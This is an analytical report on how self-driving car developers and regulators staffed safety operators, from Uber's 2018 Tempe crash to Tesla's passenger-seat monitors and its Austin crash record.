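Four days after the crash, reporters contacted all 52 companies with California testing permits to ask about their policies for safety operators. According to Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*, most of the companies that replied used two people. At Ford and Argo AI, the operator watched the road while the person in the passenger seat monitored the self-driving system on a laptop. Toyota had a similar arrangement, and its spokesman John Hanson said the two people were "in constant verbal communication". Nissan put a test engineer in the passenger seat or the back seat.

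The second person's main job was to watch the system, as it had been for Uber's taggers. These companies may have used two people because someone had to work the laptop, a need that Uber believed its tablet had removed. Their use of two people therefore doesn't show that they distrusted one person's attention. An engineer in the back of a Nissan would also have had a poorer view of the road, and of a phone in the operator's lap, than a colleague in the front.

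The replies are weak evidence of how common two-person crews were. Jalopnik did not report how many companies answered and described the crews of only a few. Companies with lone operators had good reason not to answer that week, and Uber did not immediately respond. Axios described pairs as typical in November 2018, but by then the crash had given companies a reason to add people.

Counting companies also gives a small test programme as much weight as a large one. Nissan had driven about 5,000 miles in California in the previous year. By March 2017, Uber's fleet was covering more than four times that distance every week. Even if only a few companies used lone operators, those operators could have supervised a large share of the industry's test miles.

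### Waymo's conditional rule

Waymo told Jalopnik that it began using one driver per car in 2015, six years after it started developing the technology and after a million miles of driving. From then on, a driver could work alone if the car's hardware and software were validated. Waymo still used two people for new hardware or software, in new cities, on new types of road, and apparently when the drivers were new.

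Uber's stated policy, like Waymo's, was to keep two people in the car when testing new hardware or software. But Uber's cars needed human help far more often than Waymo's, and Waymo also used a second person in unfamiliar places, even when the software was already proven.

Both policies depend on what the company counts as new. According to the NTSB, Uber's operators attended a daily briefing on the latest tests or software upgrades. If software changes that often, a company has to decide which changes are large enough to bring back the second person, and it can raise that threshold when it is short of staff.

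In 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project, it filmed people using a system that drove the car but required them to take over quickly when needed. Some slept, stared at their phones or put on make-up at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep*. The company gave up on that kind of system and aimed for full autonomy. It still needed people to supervise its test cars, and two years later it let them work alone. It could reasonably expect more attention from trained drivers whose job was to watch, though training doesn't stop people from getting sleepy.

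In June 2018 a lone Waymo driver crashed on a freeway in Mountain View, California. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* relays The Information's account from unnamed sources. The driver appeared to fall asleep after about an hour and touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving system. The driver did not respond to the car's warnings, and the car hit the median, damaging a wheel and the front bumper. Nobody was hurt. Waymo confirmed in its report to California regulators that the driver had disengaged the system and let the car drift out of its lane.

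A second person in the car would have been much more likely to prevent this crash than the Tempe crash. People usually take longer to fall asleep than a pedestrian takes to cross a lane, so a colleague has more time to act, and can wake the driver without first judging what the car is about to do. But Waymo allowed drivers to work alone in familiar places, and it had been testing in Mountain View for nearly ten years.

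Jalopnik wrote that Waymo had only recently gone from two people to one, but Waymo had said in March that it made the change in 2015. Waymo may have made the change car by car as it validated each new model, or Jalopnik may have been mistaken.

In late 2018 Waymo changed its staffing again, putting safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced cars because of safety concerns, according to The Information's *Waymo's Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and 'Driver Fatigue'*. For about a year before that, the drivers in these cars had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back. The cars had Waymo's most thoroughly vetted software and were confined to about 60 square miles around Phoenix, or 5 percent of the metropolitan area. Their return to having a driver behind the wheel suggests that validation alone was not enough to decide where the safety driver should sit.

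Moving to the driver's seat gives a person full control of the car but doesn't help them stay awake. Axios reported that by 2022 Waymo was urging other developers to adopt a fatigue programme, which included training drivers to recognise signs of fatigue and having them assess themselves before, during and after each shift.

### Uber's crew after the crash

When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, it required two people, both called mission specialists, in the car at all times. According to the NTSB, the one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency, but no longer had to log anything. The one in the passenger seat tagged events on the tablet and also monitored the road and the system.

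Uber's second crew member was supposed to catch what the operator missed, but still had to look down at a tablet. Uber trained the specialists to communicate with each other, and operators who had worked there before the crash had to complete at least 30 more hours of training focused on driving skills and communication. Uber also let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern, much as Robbie Miller had proposed before the crash.

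The new limit of 25 miles an hour gave a colleague more time to warn the operator. In Tempe, a colleague would have had about 0.6 seconds after the road straightened to notice Herzberg and shout in time for the car to stop. At 25 miles an hour, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover the same 243 feet, and full braking stops it in about 23 feet instead of 70. If the operator reacted as slowly as Vasquez did, the colleague would have nearly four seconds to notice the hazard and shout.

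Uber also restricted testing to a one-mile loop, which may have made it harder for operators to stay attentive. A car could complete up to 50 laps in the two hours before the operator's mandatory break, and some of the Sydney drivers had seemed less attentive by their second lap. A short loop has fewer surprises but is more monotonous, which strengthens the case for giving the operator someone to talk to.

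### What governments required

Arizona had no rule on crew size when Uber was testing there. A 2015 executive order allowed tests with or without a person in the car, as long as someone inside or outside could direct its movement if necessary. The governor signed a new order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. A company testing without anyone in the car now had to state in writing that, among other things, the car could bring itself to a safe stop if its system failed. A company with someone in the car, whether one operator or two, only had to follow the laws for ordinary driving.

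Pennsylvania adopted the clearest rule on crew size. In July 2018 its transportation department, PennDOT, issued guidance for companies seeking a testing permit. On roads with a posted limit above 25 miles an hour, a company needed either a second operator in the front or a single operator with enhanced training. Members of the state task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced it.

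The training option leaves a large gap because practice does not remove automation complacency. PennDOT wanted evidence of "an enhanced performance driver training plan", which suggests a focus on handling the car. Better handling helps an operator who has already seen the hazard. PennDOT separately required measures against fatigue and inattention. If the rule had applied in Tempe, Uber could still have sent Vasquez out alone at 45 miles an hour if the state had accepted its training plan.

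The permit was also voluntary, but all six developers testing in Pennsylvania had obtained one by the time of the NTSB's 2019 report, and all six were using two people. The guidance may have encouraged this, though companies had other reasons to be cautious after a death. Uber was using two people even though its cars were driving slowly enough that it didn't have to.

PennDOT later revised its guidance after roughly 40 hours of discussions with the testers. The governor then signed Act 130 in November 2022, which allows highly automated vehicles on the state's roads with or without a human driver, according to PennDOT's *Automated Vehicles*. The Act's section on operating these vehicles, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires any driver to have a suitable licence but does not mention a second person. The driver may supervise from elsewhere in the United States (PennDOT, 2024). The Act left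 further details to PennDOT, which in December 2023 updated its guidelines for cars with a driver on board. The Act alone therefore doesn't settle whether a lone operator still needs extra training above 25 miles an hour.

California has focused on who the operator is and how much testing a company has done. The NTSB's 2019 list of the state's main conditions for testing with an operator included special training and active monitoring of the car, but not a second person. A March 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Qualifications* required companies to give the state each test driver's name and licence number. Under the state's 2026 rules, companies must start with human safety drivers, and cars must complete 50,000 test miles before the next phase, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

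A mileage requirement encourages a company to run as many cars as it can staff, which favours one operator per car, though 50,000 miles is little for a large fleet.

In its 2018 guidance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, suggested that states consider requirements for the drivers of test cars but gave no examples. In June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing.

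The NTSB did not ask for a two-person rule either, although it had criticised Uber for removing the second operator. It recommended that Arizona make companies apply for permission and submit a plan for managing inattentive operators. It also wanted NHTSA to check whether companies' safety plans included adequate monitoring of operators. A company could then argue for using a lone operator with other safeguards, but the agency would have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

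### Codes and standards

The Department for Transport's 2019 code of practice for trials in Britain focuses on the operator's competence, at least in the parts that Calvert and colleagues summarise. The safety driver or operator is responsible for the vehicle at all times, whether or not it is driving itself. On public roads, they should have several years' experience with that class of vehicle. They should also understand the system's limits well enough to anticipate when they will need to take over. An operator who meets these requirements can still look at a phone and miss the need to take over.

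In March 2015, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3018, its guidelines for road tests of prototype systems. According to the NTSB, that edition assumes that a person in the car will supervise the test. It covers how to train and oversee operators and how to move to more complex roads in stages. This staged approach is consistent with Waymo's practice of using two people in new places, since both are precautions against the risk of unfamiliar roads.

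### New cities in 2025 and 2026

Recent public descriptions of tests usually reveal whether someone is behind the wheel but not whether anyone is in the next seat. Nuro, a self-driving company, began testing robotaxis built by the carmaker Lucid in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston in December 2025. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests ran around the clock with an operator always in the driver's seat. This could mean a lone operator or a two-person crew. Crew size matters especially in a programme that runs all night, when operators are more likely to be sleepy.

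These robotaxis will carry passengers for Uber, which is again involved in testing on public roads. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) reports that the partners started testing with nobody behind the wheel in November 2026. Nuro had already tested the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they had to deal with pedestrians and with other road users who failed to give way. Faisal reports that California had given Nuro a permit for driverless testing of the Lucid car in May, and that only six companies held such permits.

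PennDOT's *Current Certificate Holders* lists Waymo's operations in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh only as having a driver on board, so it doesn't show whether the company still uses two people in new cities. Like Arizona in 2018, Pennsylvania mainly distinguishes between one person and none. A company could move from two people to one in a new city without changing its entry on the list.

### Do these rules put the second person in the right place?

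| | When may one person work alone? | Deciding factor | Background to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, late 2017 to March 2018 | Except when testing new hardware or software | Novelty of the system | A tablet had simplified logging |
| Waymo, as described in March 2018 | With validated systems in familiar cities and on familiar types of road | Maturity of the system, familiarity of the place | Six years of development and a million miles |
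| Uber, from December 2018 | Never | None | Internal and outside reviews after the Tempe crash |
| Pennsylvania, from July 2018 | Up to 25 mph, or above that with enhanced training | Speed | The Tempe crash |
| Arizona, March 2018 | Always | None | No rule on crew size |

Waymo's rule looks backwards from the point of view of attention. Like Uber's, it removes the colleague just when the software becomes reliable enough to make the operator complacent. But the rule can still make sense, because new software makes more mistakes. If the software makes E dangerous errors per million miles, a lone operator misses a fraction q₁ of them and a two-person crew misses a fraction q₂, then the second person prevents this many misses per million miles:

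E × (q₁ − q₂)

A second person can prevent more missed errors in a car with new software than in one with mature software, even if they improve the operator's attention far more in the mature car. Suppose new software makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles, and a lone operator misses 5 percent of them while a crew misses 4 percent. The second person prevents ten misses. Mature software makes only ten errors over the same distance, but a complacent lone operator misses half of them while a crew misses 20 percent, so the second person prevents three misses.

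These figures are invented, and the answer depends on how quickly errors fall as the software improves. If the mature software made more than about 33 errors per million miles, the second person would prevent more misses at that stage. A company could estimate its error rate from interventions and from simulations of what would have happened without them. It would have to test its crews as well as its software to estimate the two miss rates.

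Pennsylvania's speed rule has a different weakness, which is that a second person has less time to shout a warning at higher speeds. On fast roads, that person is probably worth more for keeping the operator awake and off the phone than as a lookout. It still makes sense to demand more safeguards at higher speeds, because crashes do more harm and the operator has less time to react. Calvert and colleagues mention particular concern about taking over from automation above 40 miles an hour in some urban settings.

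Waymo has a better reason for its extra caution in new places, because a new city can present situations that are new to the software, and the operators are still learning the roads. But operators may pay less attention once they know a route, which is also when the rule stops requiring a second person. Vasquez knew the Tempe loop well, so she would still have been alone under a rule that required two people only on unfamiliar roads.

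## Why did Tesla put its monitor in the passenger seat, and what could that person do?

Tesla doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it left the driver's seat empty. The most likely reason is that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised driverless rides in Austin by June 2025. With an employee in the passenger seat, he could say that nobody was driving, and someone on board could still stop the car. That person had no pedals and could not steer properly. This may not have mattered much on slow city streets, but Tesla put its monitors behind the wheel when the cars went onto highways in September 2025.

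### The launch in Austin

On 22 June 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Model Y cars with nobody in the driver's seat. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) put the fleet at 10 or 12 cars, though other reports gave figures of up to 20. Tesla watched the cars remotely and kept them inside a limited area. It also planned to avoid bad weather and difficult intersections, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. Most of the first riders were influencers Tesla had invited.

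The day before the launch, The Express Tribune's *Tesla's 'Robotaxi' won't be driverless, set to launch with 'human monitors'* (2025) noted that Musk had earlier pledged rides with "no one in the car". But the invitations said a "safety monitor" would sit in the front passenger seat.

Mathews (2025), in *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*, reported in late May that Tesla had started testing these cars in Austin with someone at the wheel just a few weeks earlier. This means the company moved its employee out of the driver's seat after about two months of local testing.

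### Which controls did the monitor have?

At the launch, Fortune (2025) wrote that it was unclear what influence, if any, the monitors had over the car. Most later descriptions of their controls are based on riders' videos.

The monitor's best-documented control was a command on the centre touchscreen. Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* (2025) describes a rider's video, filmed two days after the launch, of the monitor pressing a button labelled "Stop in Lane". Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) lists buttons for pulling over and stopping in lane among the features of the ride, so passengers may have had the same commands.

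The evidence for a separate emergency button is weaker. Many livestreams showed monitors gripping a handle to the right of their seat. Engadget suggested it might contain emergency controls but said nobody had confirmed this. AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas* said the monitor held a button that would stop the car immediately, but added that Tesla had not clarified what the monitor could do. By August, Electrek (2025), an electric vehicle news site, was describing employees with "their fingers on a kill switch".

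Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and fire crews, makes it more plausible that monitors could stop the car with the door button. According to the plan, the car should leave its self-driving mode and park when a cabin door opens or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. A Model Y's front doors have an electric release button on the inside handle, so the monitors may simply have kept a thumb over it. But the plan's instructions are for immobilising a car, and they don't cover how the car would react if a door opened at 40 miles an hour.

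Whether a monitor could use the steering wheel is mostly guesswork. The Bahraini news site GDN Online judged that someone in the passenger seat probably couldn't grab the wheel or hit the brakes. An adult can usually reach a car's steering wheel from that seat, but not the pedals. In April 2025 Tesla told California regulators that manual steering or braking would disengage the system it was testing there, according to Mathews. If the Austin cars worked the same way, a monitor who pulled on the wheel would have switched off the automated driving system with nobody in position to press the brake pedal.

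### An intervention from the passenger seat

In the intervention captured on video, a delivery truck ahead of the Tesla began to parallel park. The Tesla's steering wheel was turning sharply right, apparently towards the same space. The monitor pressed the button on the screen rather than wait for the car to resolve the conflict. The car stopped, and the rider, who had reached his destination, got out.

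Stopping was a good response because both vehicles were moving slowly and the Tesla could safely stay where it was. The video doesn't show whether the car would have stopped on its own. Someone in the driver's seat could also have braked, or steered left and driven on.

| | Passenger-seat monitor | Operator in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Commands the software to stop | Presses the pedal as gently or as hard as needed |
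| Steering around a hazard | Only by reaching across | Yes |
| Accelerating out of danger | No | Yes |
| Moving the car after a stop | Waits for remote help or changes seats | Drives on |

How quickly a monitor can stop the car depends on where the button is and how hard the software brakes. With speed v, braking rate a and a delay t before braking starts, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² / 2a

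The next table applies the formula to a car travelling at 35 miles an hour, using assumed delays. The harder braking rate, 0.92 g, is the one police measured after the Tempe crash, and 0.3 g produces a firm but comfortable stop.

| Method | Delay | Distance at 0.92 g | Distance at 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a thumb on a button | 0.2 seconds | 55 feet | 147 feet |
| Operator moving a foot to the brake | 0.5 seconds | 70 feet | 162 feet |
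| Monitor finding a button on a screen | 1.5 seconds | 121 feet | 213 feet |

A monitor with a thumb already on a button could stop the car sooner than an operator if the software brakes as hard as a frightened driver would. If the monitor has to find the right place on a touchscreen instead, they react a full second later than the operator. Braking force matters even more than this delay, but Tesla doesn't seem to have published how hard the car brakes on command.

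*'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) cites a near-accident in which a robotaxi drove towards an oncoming train. A monitor who reacts early can stop the car short of the tracks. If the car is already on the tracks, somebody has to drive it off, and a stop command would make things worse. The same applies to a car that has strayed into an oncoming lane.

If the car won't move, the monitor may also have to get out, often in the middle of the road, and walk round to the driver's seat, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, which draws on Electrek's reporting. After an incident on a ride with the Tesla shareholder Ark Invest, Electrek argued that this endangered the monitors. According to Tesla's plan for first responders, remote staff can move a stopped car, so the monitor may not always have needed to get out.

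### What the seat may do to attention

No published study appears to have measured where Tesla's monitors looked or how their attention changed over a shift. Like lone operators, they had to wait a long time for rare events. Some features of the job probably helped them stay attentive, while others probably made it harder.

The monitor's hand on the handle resembles the hovering posture that Uber required of its operators, partly to keep them alert. The early riders also helped keep monitors attentive, because many were livestreaming and a monitor who looked at a phone risked being seen by thousands of viewers. A colleague in the next seat would rarely be as strong a deterrent, but the effect of the livestreams presumably weakened as ordinary customers replaced the influencers. Engadget reports that riders who tried to talk to their monitors had limited success, so conversation probably gave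 the monitors little stimulation.

The limited controls may have made monitors slower to act. An operator who brakes unnecessarily can carry on with little harm done, but a monitor's false alarm can strand a paying customer in a live traffic lane, possibly on camera. According to signal detection theory, these worse consequences will make the monitor want stronger evidence before pressing the button, and waiting for it leaves less time to stop.

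Tesla's remote staff and the monitor were both watching the same car, an arrangement that led people to check less carefully in the laboratory. Each may have relied on the other to notice a problem. Tesla doesn't disclose how many cars each remote employee covers, so it's hard to say how closely they could have watched each one.

### From the passenger seat to an empty car

Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area began at the end of July 2025 with an employee behind the wheel. In its quarterly report, Tesla (2025) worded its description carefully, calling it a "ride-hailing service in the Bay Area using Robotaxi technology".

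On 1 September Tesla extended its Austin service to highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* reported that monitors had moved to the driver's seat. In a reply on X, quoted by Teslarati, Tesla said this applied only to trips with highway driving, "as a self-imposed cautious first step toward expanding to highways". Monitors therefore stayed in the passenger seat on other trips.

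Musk told investors in October that he expected no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year, according to a summary of the call on VectorShift. In December he announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that public rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described as "a few" of the fleet's vehicles.

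At first, cars carrying safety monitors followed these robotaxis, according to Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026) also reports what looked like a chase car in a rider's video. An employee in a following car can help after something has gone wrong but is badly placed to see a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi. It isn't clear whether anyone in the chase cars could stop the robotaxi remotely.

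The date the last monitors left Austin is uncertain. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, says they were gone by 22 June 2026. Its source was an anniversary post by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor and social-media personality.

The better evidence points to August. Ethan McKanna runs Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies mainly on riders whose apps log their trips. None of the 170 Austin rides it logged over two weeks that month had a monitor, and he said Austin had "seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now", according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The rides weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, Tesla could still have had monitors on up to about 2 percent of trips. McKanna had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi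 team. He had found that some of the site's figures lagged, so the change may have come somewhat before he saw it.

A human may still be involved when the front seat is empty. Bonk notes that some rides that looked unsupervised turned out to be connected to remote human drivers. Tesla doesn't say how often its remote staff step in.

In September 2026 Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). The cars have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a monitor could not take over the driving. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a Stop button between the ceiling lights that makes the car pull over immediately and connects the rider to support staff. The rider now has part of the monitor's old job, but no duty to watch the road.

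Tesla's Robotaxi service has kept growing without monitors. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the autonomous fleet was due to start carrying passengers in San Antonio on 9 November, bringing the total to eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In the Bay Area, Tesla still has someone behind the wheel.

### Earlier uses of the passenger seat

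Other companies put safety drivers in the passenger seat before Tesla did. Drive.ai, a start-up that Apple bought in 2019, had demonstrated a self-driving car whose only safety driver sat there. Some of Waymo's Phoenix cars had also carried their safety drivers in that seat before late 2018.

Cruise used the passenger seat as a step towards an empty car. In October, Hackaday (2020) described Cruise and Waymo as going "unattended", but when Cruise began driving in San Francisco with an empty driver's seat that December, an employee still rode in the passenger seat and could stop the car. Beijing set out similar steps in its permits. In 2022 the city let Baidu and Pony.ai, two Chinese developers, offer rides with the safety employee in the front passenger seat. Under later permits, that person moved to the back seat and then out of the car.

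This sequence is sound for testing because a monitor who can only stop the car can't hide the software's mistakes by steering around them, but can still end a dangerous situation. The step makes sense once stopping can fix most of the software's remaining mistakes.

Tesla reached that step after two months of local testing. Waymo tested in Austin for six months with a safety driver and six months without one before opening its commercial service there, according to Electrek. Two months is a short time in which to learn what kinds of mistakes remain, although Tesla also had experience from the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. Tesla decided for itself when to move to the next stage in Austin, whereas in Beijing the city made that decision for developers.

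### Why not the driver's seat?

Texas law allowed Tesla to put its monitor in the passenger seat but did not require it to. Under a 2017 law, a car could operate without a human driver if it obeyed traffic laws, had a recording device and met federal standards. Two days before the launch, the governor signed a law, effective 1 September, that required companies to get state approval before running cars without a driver. Smart Cities Dive reported that some lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until then, but the company launched under the 2017 law.

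Electrek suspects that monitors moved behind the wheel that September because of the new law, rather than the risks of highway driving. A Level 2 system needs constant supervision by a human driver, while a Level 4 system can drive without one under specified conditions. Electrek argues that putting a person in the driver's seat turned the service back into a Level 2 system, so Tesla didn't have to meet the new requirements. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators* also describes the move as a response to the state's rules.

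The timing fits the law as an explanation, but Tesla also expanded onto highways that day, so it fits highway risk too. To avoid the law altogether, Tesla would have needed to move the monitors on every trip. Mathews also explains that a system's level depends on what the company designs it to do, not on how the company tests it. In its plan for first responders, dated 21 August, Tesla had already described the robotaxi's system as Level 4. Highway risk seems the simpler explanation, though the law may have made the decision easier.

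California's rules explain the Bay Area arrangement better. According to a 2026 report on GDN Online, Tesla had no permit there to run a robotaxi service or to test driverless cars without a safety driver. Tesla described the system in its California tests as Level 2 in its April 2025 email to the state's regulators. That same summer, it left the driver's seat empty in Austin, where the law allowed it. Tesla clearly could have staffed that seat, since it put someone at the wheel in California, where the law required it.

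Tesla put a monitor in the car out of caution. Musk had said the company would be "super paranoid" about safety in Austin. But caution doesn't explain the choice of seat, because a monitor has more control in the driver's seat, and Tesla's own statement about highways treated that seat as the more cautious option. Tesla may have thought the difference too small to matter at city speeds. Even Electrek, one of the arrangement's harshest critics, conceded that it "didn't add a ton of risk" on slower streets.

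The remaining explanation is that an empty driver's seat helped Tesla's public claims. Electrek called the arrangement "purely for optics". This is an inference about motive that no Tesla document or employee has confirmed, but executives' statements about the service support it. On the next earnings call, Musk said Tesla had provided "our first drives with no one in the driver's seat", according to a transcript on VectorShift. This was a narrower claim than "no one in the car", and it was true only because the monitor sat in the passenger seat. In October, Elluswamy reported more than 250,000 miles driven this way in Austin and gave the Bay Area's miles separately.

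Investors gave Tesla a strong reason to want to make that claim by June. When Mathews wrote in May, Tesla's shares had fallen about 16 percent that year, and its sales were down in the United States, China and Europe. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told clients that most of the potential rise in Tesla's value depended on its autonomous vehicles, beginning with the June launch. A service with safety drivers would have met the deadline, but it would have looked much like the driver-assistance software Tesla already sold.

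Labour cost is a poor explanation for the choice of seat, since a monitor in the passenger seat costs about as much as an operator in the driver's seat. Tesla could save money only by removing the employee, and when it first did so in January 2026, it had other employees follow in a second car.

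## What does the crash record show about cars with a passenger-seat monitor?

Tesla reported 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026 involving cars with a monitor on board. Nearly all happened at low speed, and in about half of them someone else ran into the Tesla. The record shows that monitors failed to prevent some avoidable bumps, but it doesn't show how many crashes they did prevent. After Tesla began removing monitors, its cars seem to have crashed slightly less often per mile. This is weak evidence against monitors, because the software, the cities and the cars also changed, and the mileage figures are rough.

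### What Tesla had to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies that the agency names to report certain crashes on public roads. The requirement applies if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the car had a safety operator. This version of the order took effect six days before Tesla's Austin launch.

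A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed. It reports lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must also report damage below that amount if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. For example, it may have to report a scraped kerb but not a light bump from behind.

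Each entry gives the company, the model, the month, the road conditions, what the car collided with and a short narrative. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. Companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size.

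The narrative is the part of a crash report most likely to show what a monitor did. Tesla withheld all of its narratives for most of a year. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other developer of automated driving systems did this. Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially, but by mid-May 2026 it had refiled the reports with the narratives public.

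### The 17 crashes

Alvarez (2026), in *FULL CONTEXT*, lists the reports with their speeds, which average 5.9 miles an hour.

| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph (stationary in six) |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit a fixed or parked object | 6 | 1 to 18 mph |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 mph |
| An employee driving the Tesla remotely hit something | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

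Two crashes caused minor injuries. In one, an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla that was creeping forward at a yield sign, and the monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. In the other, a remote driver drove the car into a fence. No passengers were on board, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

The latest count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Its late November 2026 tally of NHTSA data lists 19 crashes with monitors, still with two injuries, and 24 crashes without them.

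Some of these monitors may have been in the driver's seat, where Tesla began putting them in September 2025 for trips that included highways. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitor was behind the wheel in both remote-driving crashes, but Tesla wrote only that a monitor was present.

### What the monitors did

In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and would not move, so the monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver drove the car into a construction barricade.

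Tesla didn't report whether either monitor tried to stop the car, or whether the stop command works while someone is driving remotely. At eight miles an hour, a car crosses a 30-foot street in about two and a half seconds, which is long enough to press a button. But a monitor who has just asked a colleague to take over may reasonably expect the colleague to drive properly.

The six collisions with objects are a better test of monitoring. One Tesla hit a metal chain at six miles an hour while entering a parking lot. At that speed, a monitor who needs 1.5 seconds to find the on-screen button can stop the car within about 17 feet, assuming gentle braking at 0.3 g. A monitor who had spotted the chain and realised the car wasn't going to stop could therefore probably have prevented the crash. Another Tesla clipped a trailer hitch at 18 miles an hour, and the same monitor would have needed about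 76 feet to stop from that speed.

Sitting in the passenger seat may also have made some of these objects harder to see. One Tesla scraped its left mirror on a parked tow truck, which would have been right beside an operator at the wheel but on the far side of the car from a monitor in the passenger seat. Two others hit a pole and a kerb while reversing, and a monitor would have had to turn round or watch a camera view to see them.

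None of the 17 narratives mentions a monitor looking away, falling asleep or pressing a stop control. This is weak evidence that the monitors were attentive, because Tesla wrote the narratives and had little reason to report a lapse. A monitor who was watching closely could also have misjudged a gap of a few inches.

### How often did the cars crash?

Published crash rates rely on mileage figures that Tesla gives investors. The clearest figure for Austin alone is still the 250,000 miles Tesla reported in October 2025. Its Bay Area cars had driven more than a million miles by then, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

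Later figures are totals for paid miles. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) gives more than 600,000 by late January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported about 700,000 by the end of November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing the mid-January estimate by the 14 crashes known at the time gives the widely repeated rate of one crash every 57,000 miles.

Those totals may include the Bay Area, since Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) shows them beside a list of cities that includes it. The Austin cars drove about 2,000 miles a day up to the October call. To reach 700,000 miles by the end of November without Bay Area miles, they would have had to drive more than five times as far each day after that.

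If the mileage total includes Bay Area miles, Austin's crash rate looks too low, because Tesla treats its Bay Area service as driver assistance, for which NHTSA doesn't require reports of minor crashes. But paid miles leave out driving without a customer, which makes the rate look too high, since at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passengers on board.

Chance adds more uncertainty. The released reports list 15 crashes before the end of January, one more than Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent Poisson interval for the expected number of crashes is 8.4 to 24.7. Dividing the miles driven by each end of this interval gives the range for miles per crash.

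| Mileage used | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000, Austin only, to October 2025 | 7 | 36,000 | 17,000 to 89,000 |
| 440,000, if Austin kept its early pace until 22 January | 15 | 29,000 | 18,000 to 52,000 |
| 600,000, Tesla's paid total in January | 15 | 40,000 | 24,000 to 71,000 |
| 800,000, the press estimate | 15 | 53,000 | 32,000 to 95,000 |

The exact date of one October crash isn't public. If it happened before Tesla's call, the first row would have eight crashes. The second row is probably too pessimistic because Tesla was adding cars.

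These rates include crashes that no monitor could have prevented, such as a bus sideswiping a car stopped at a red light. The six collisions with objects amount to one every 133,000 miles, based on the 800,000-mile estimate, with an interval from 61,000 to 363,000 miles.

### Comparisons with human drivers and Waymo

Fortune compared the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis with two estimates for human drivers. Tesla's safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and an estimate based on NHTSA data gives one crash every 500,000 miles. The robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people by the first estimate and about eight times as often by the second. But people rarely report collisions as minor as clipping a parking-lot chain at six miles an hour, which Tesla had to report. Excluding crashes that other people caused from Tesla's count alone would be unfair, since human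 drivers get rear-ended too.

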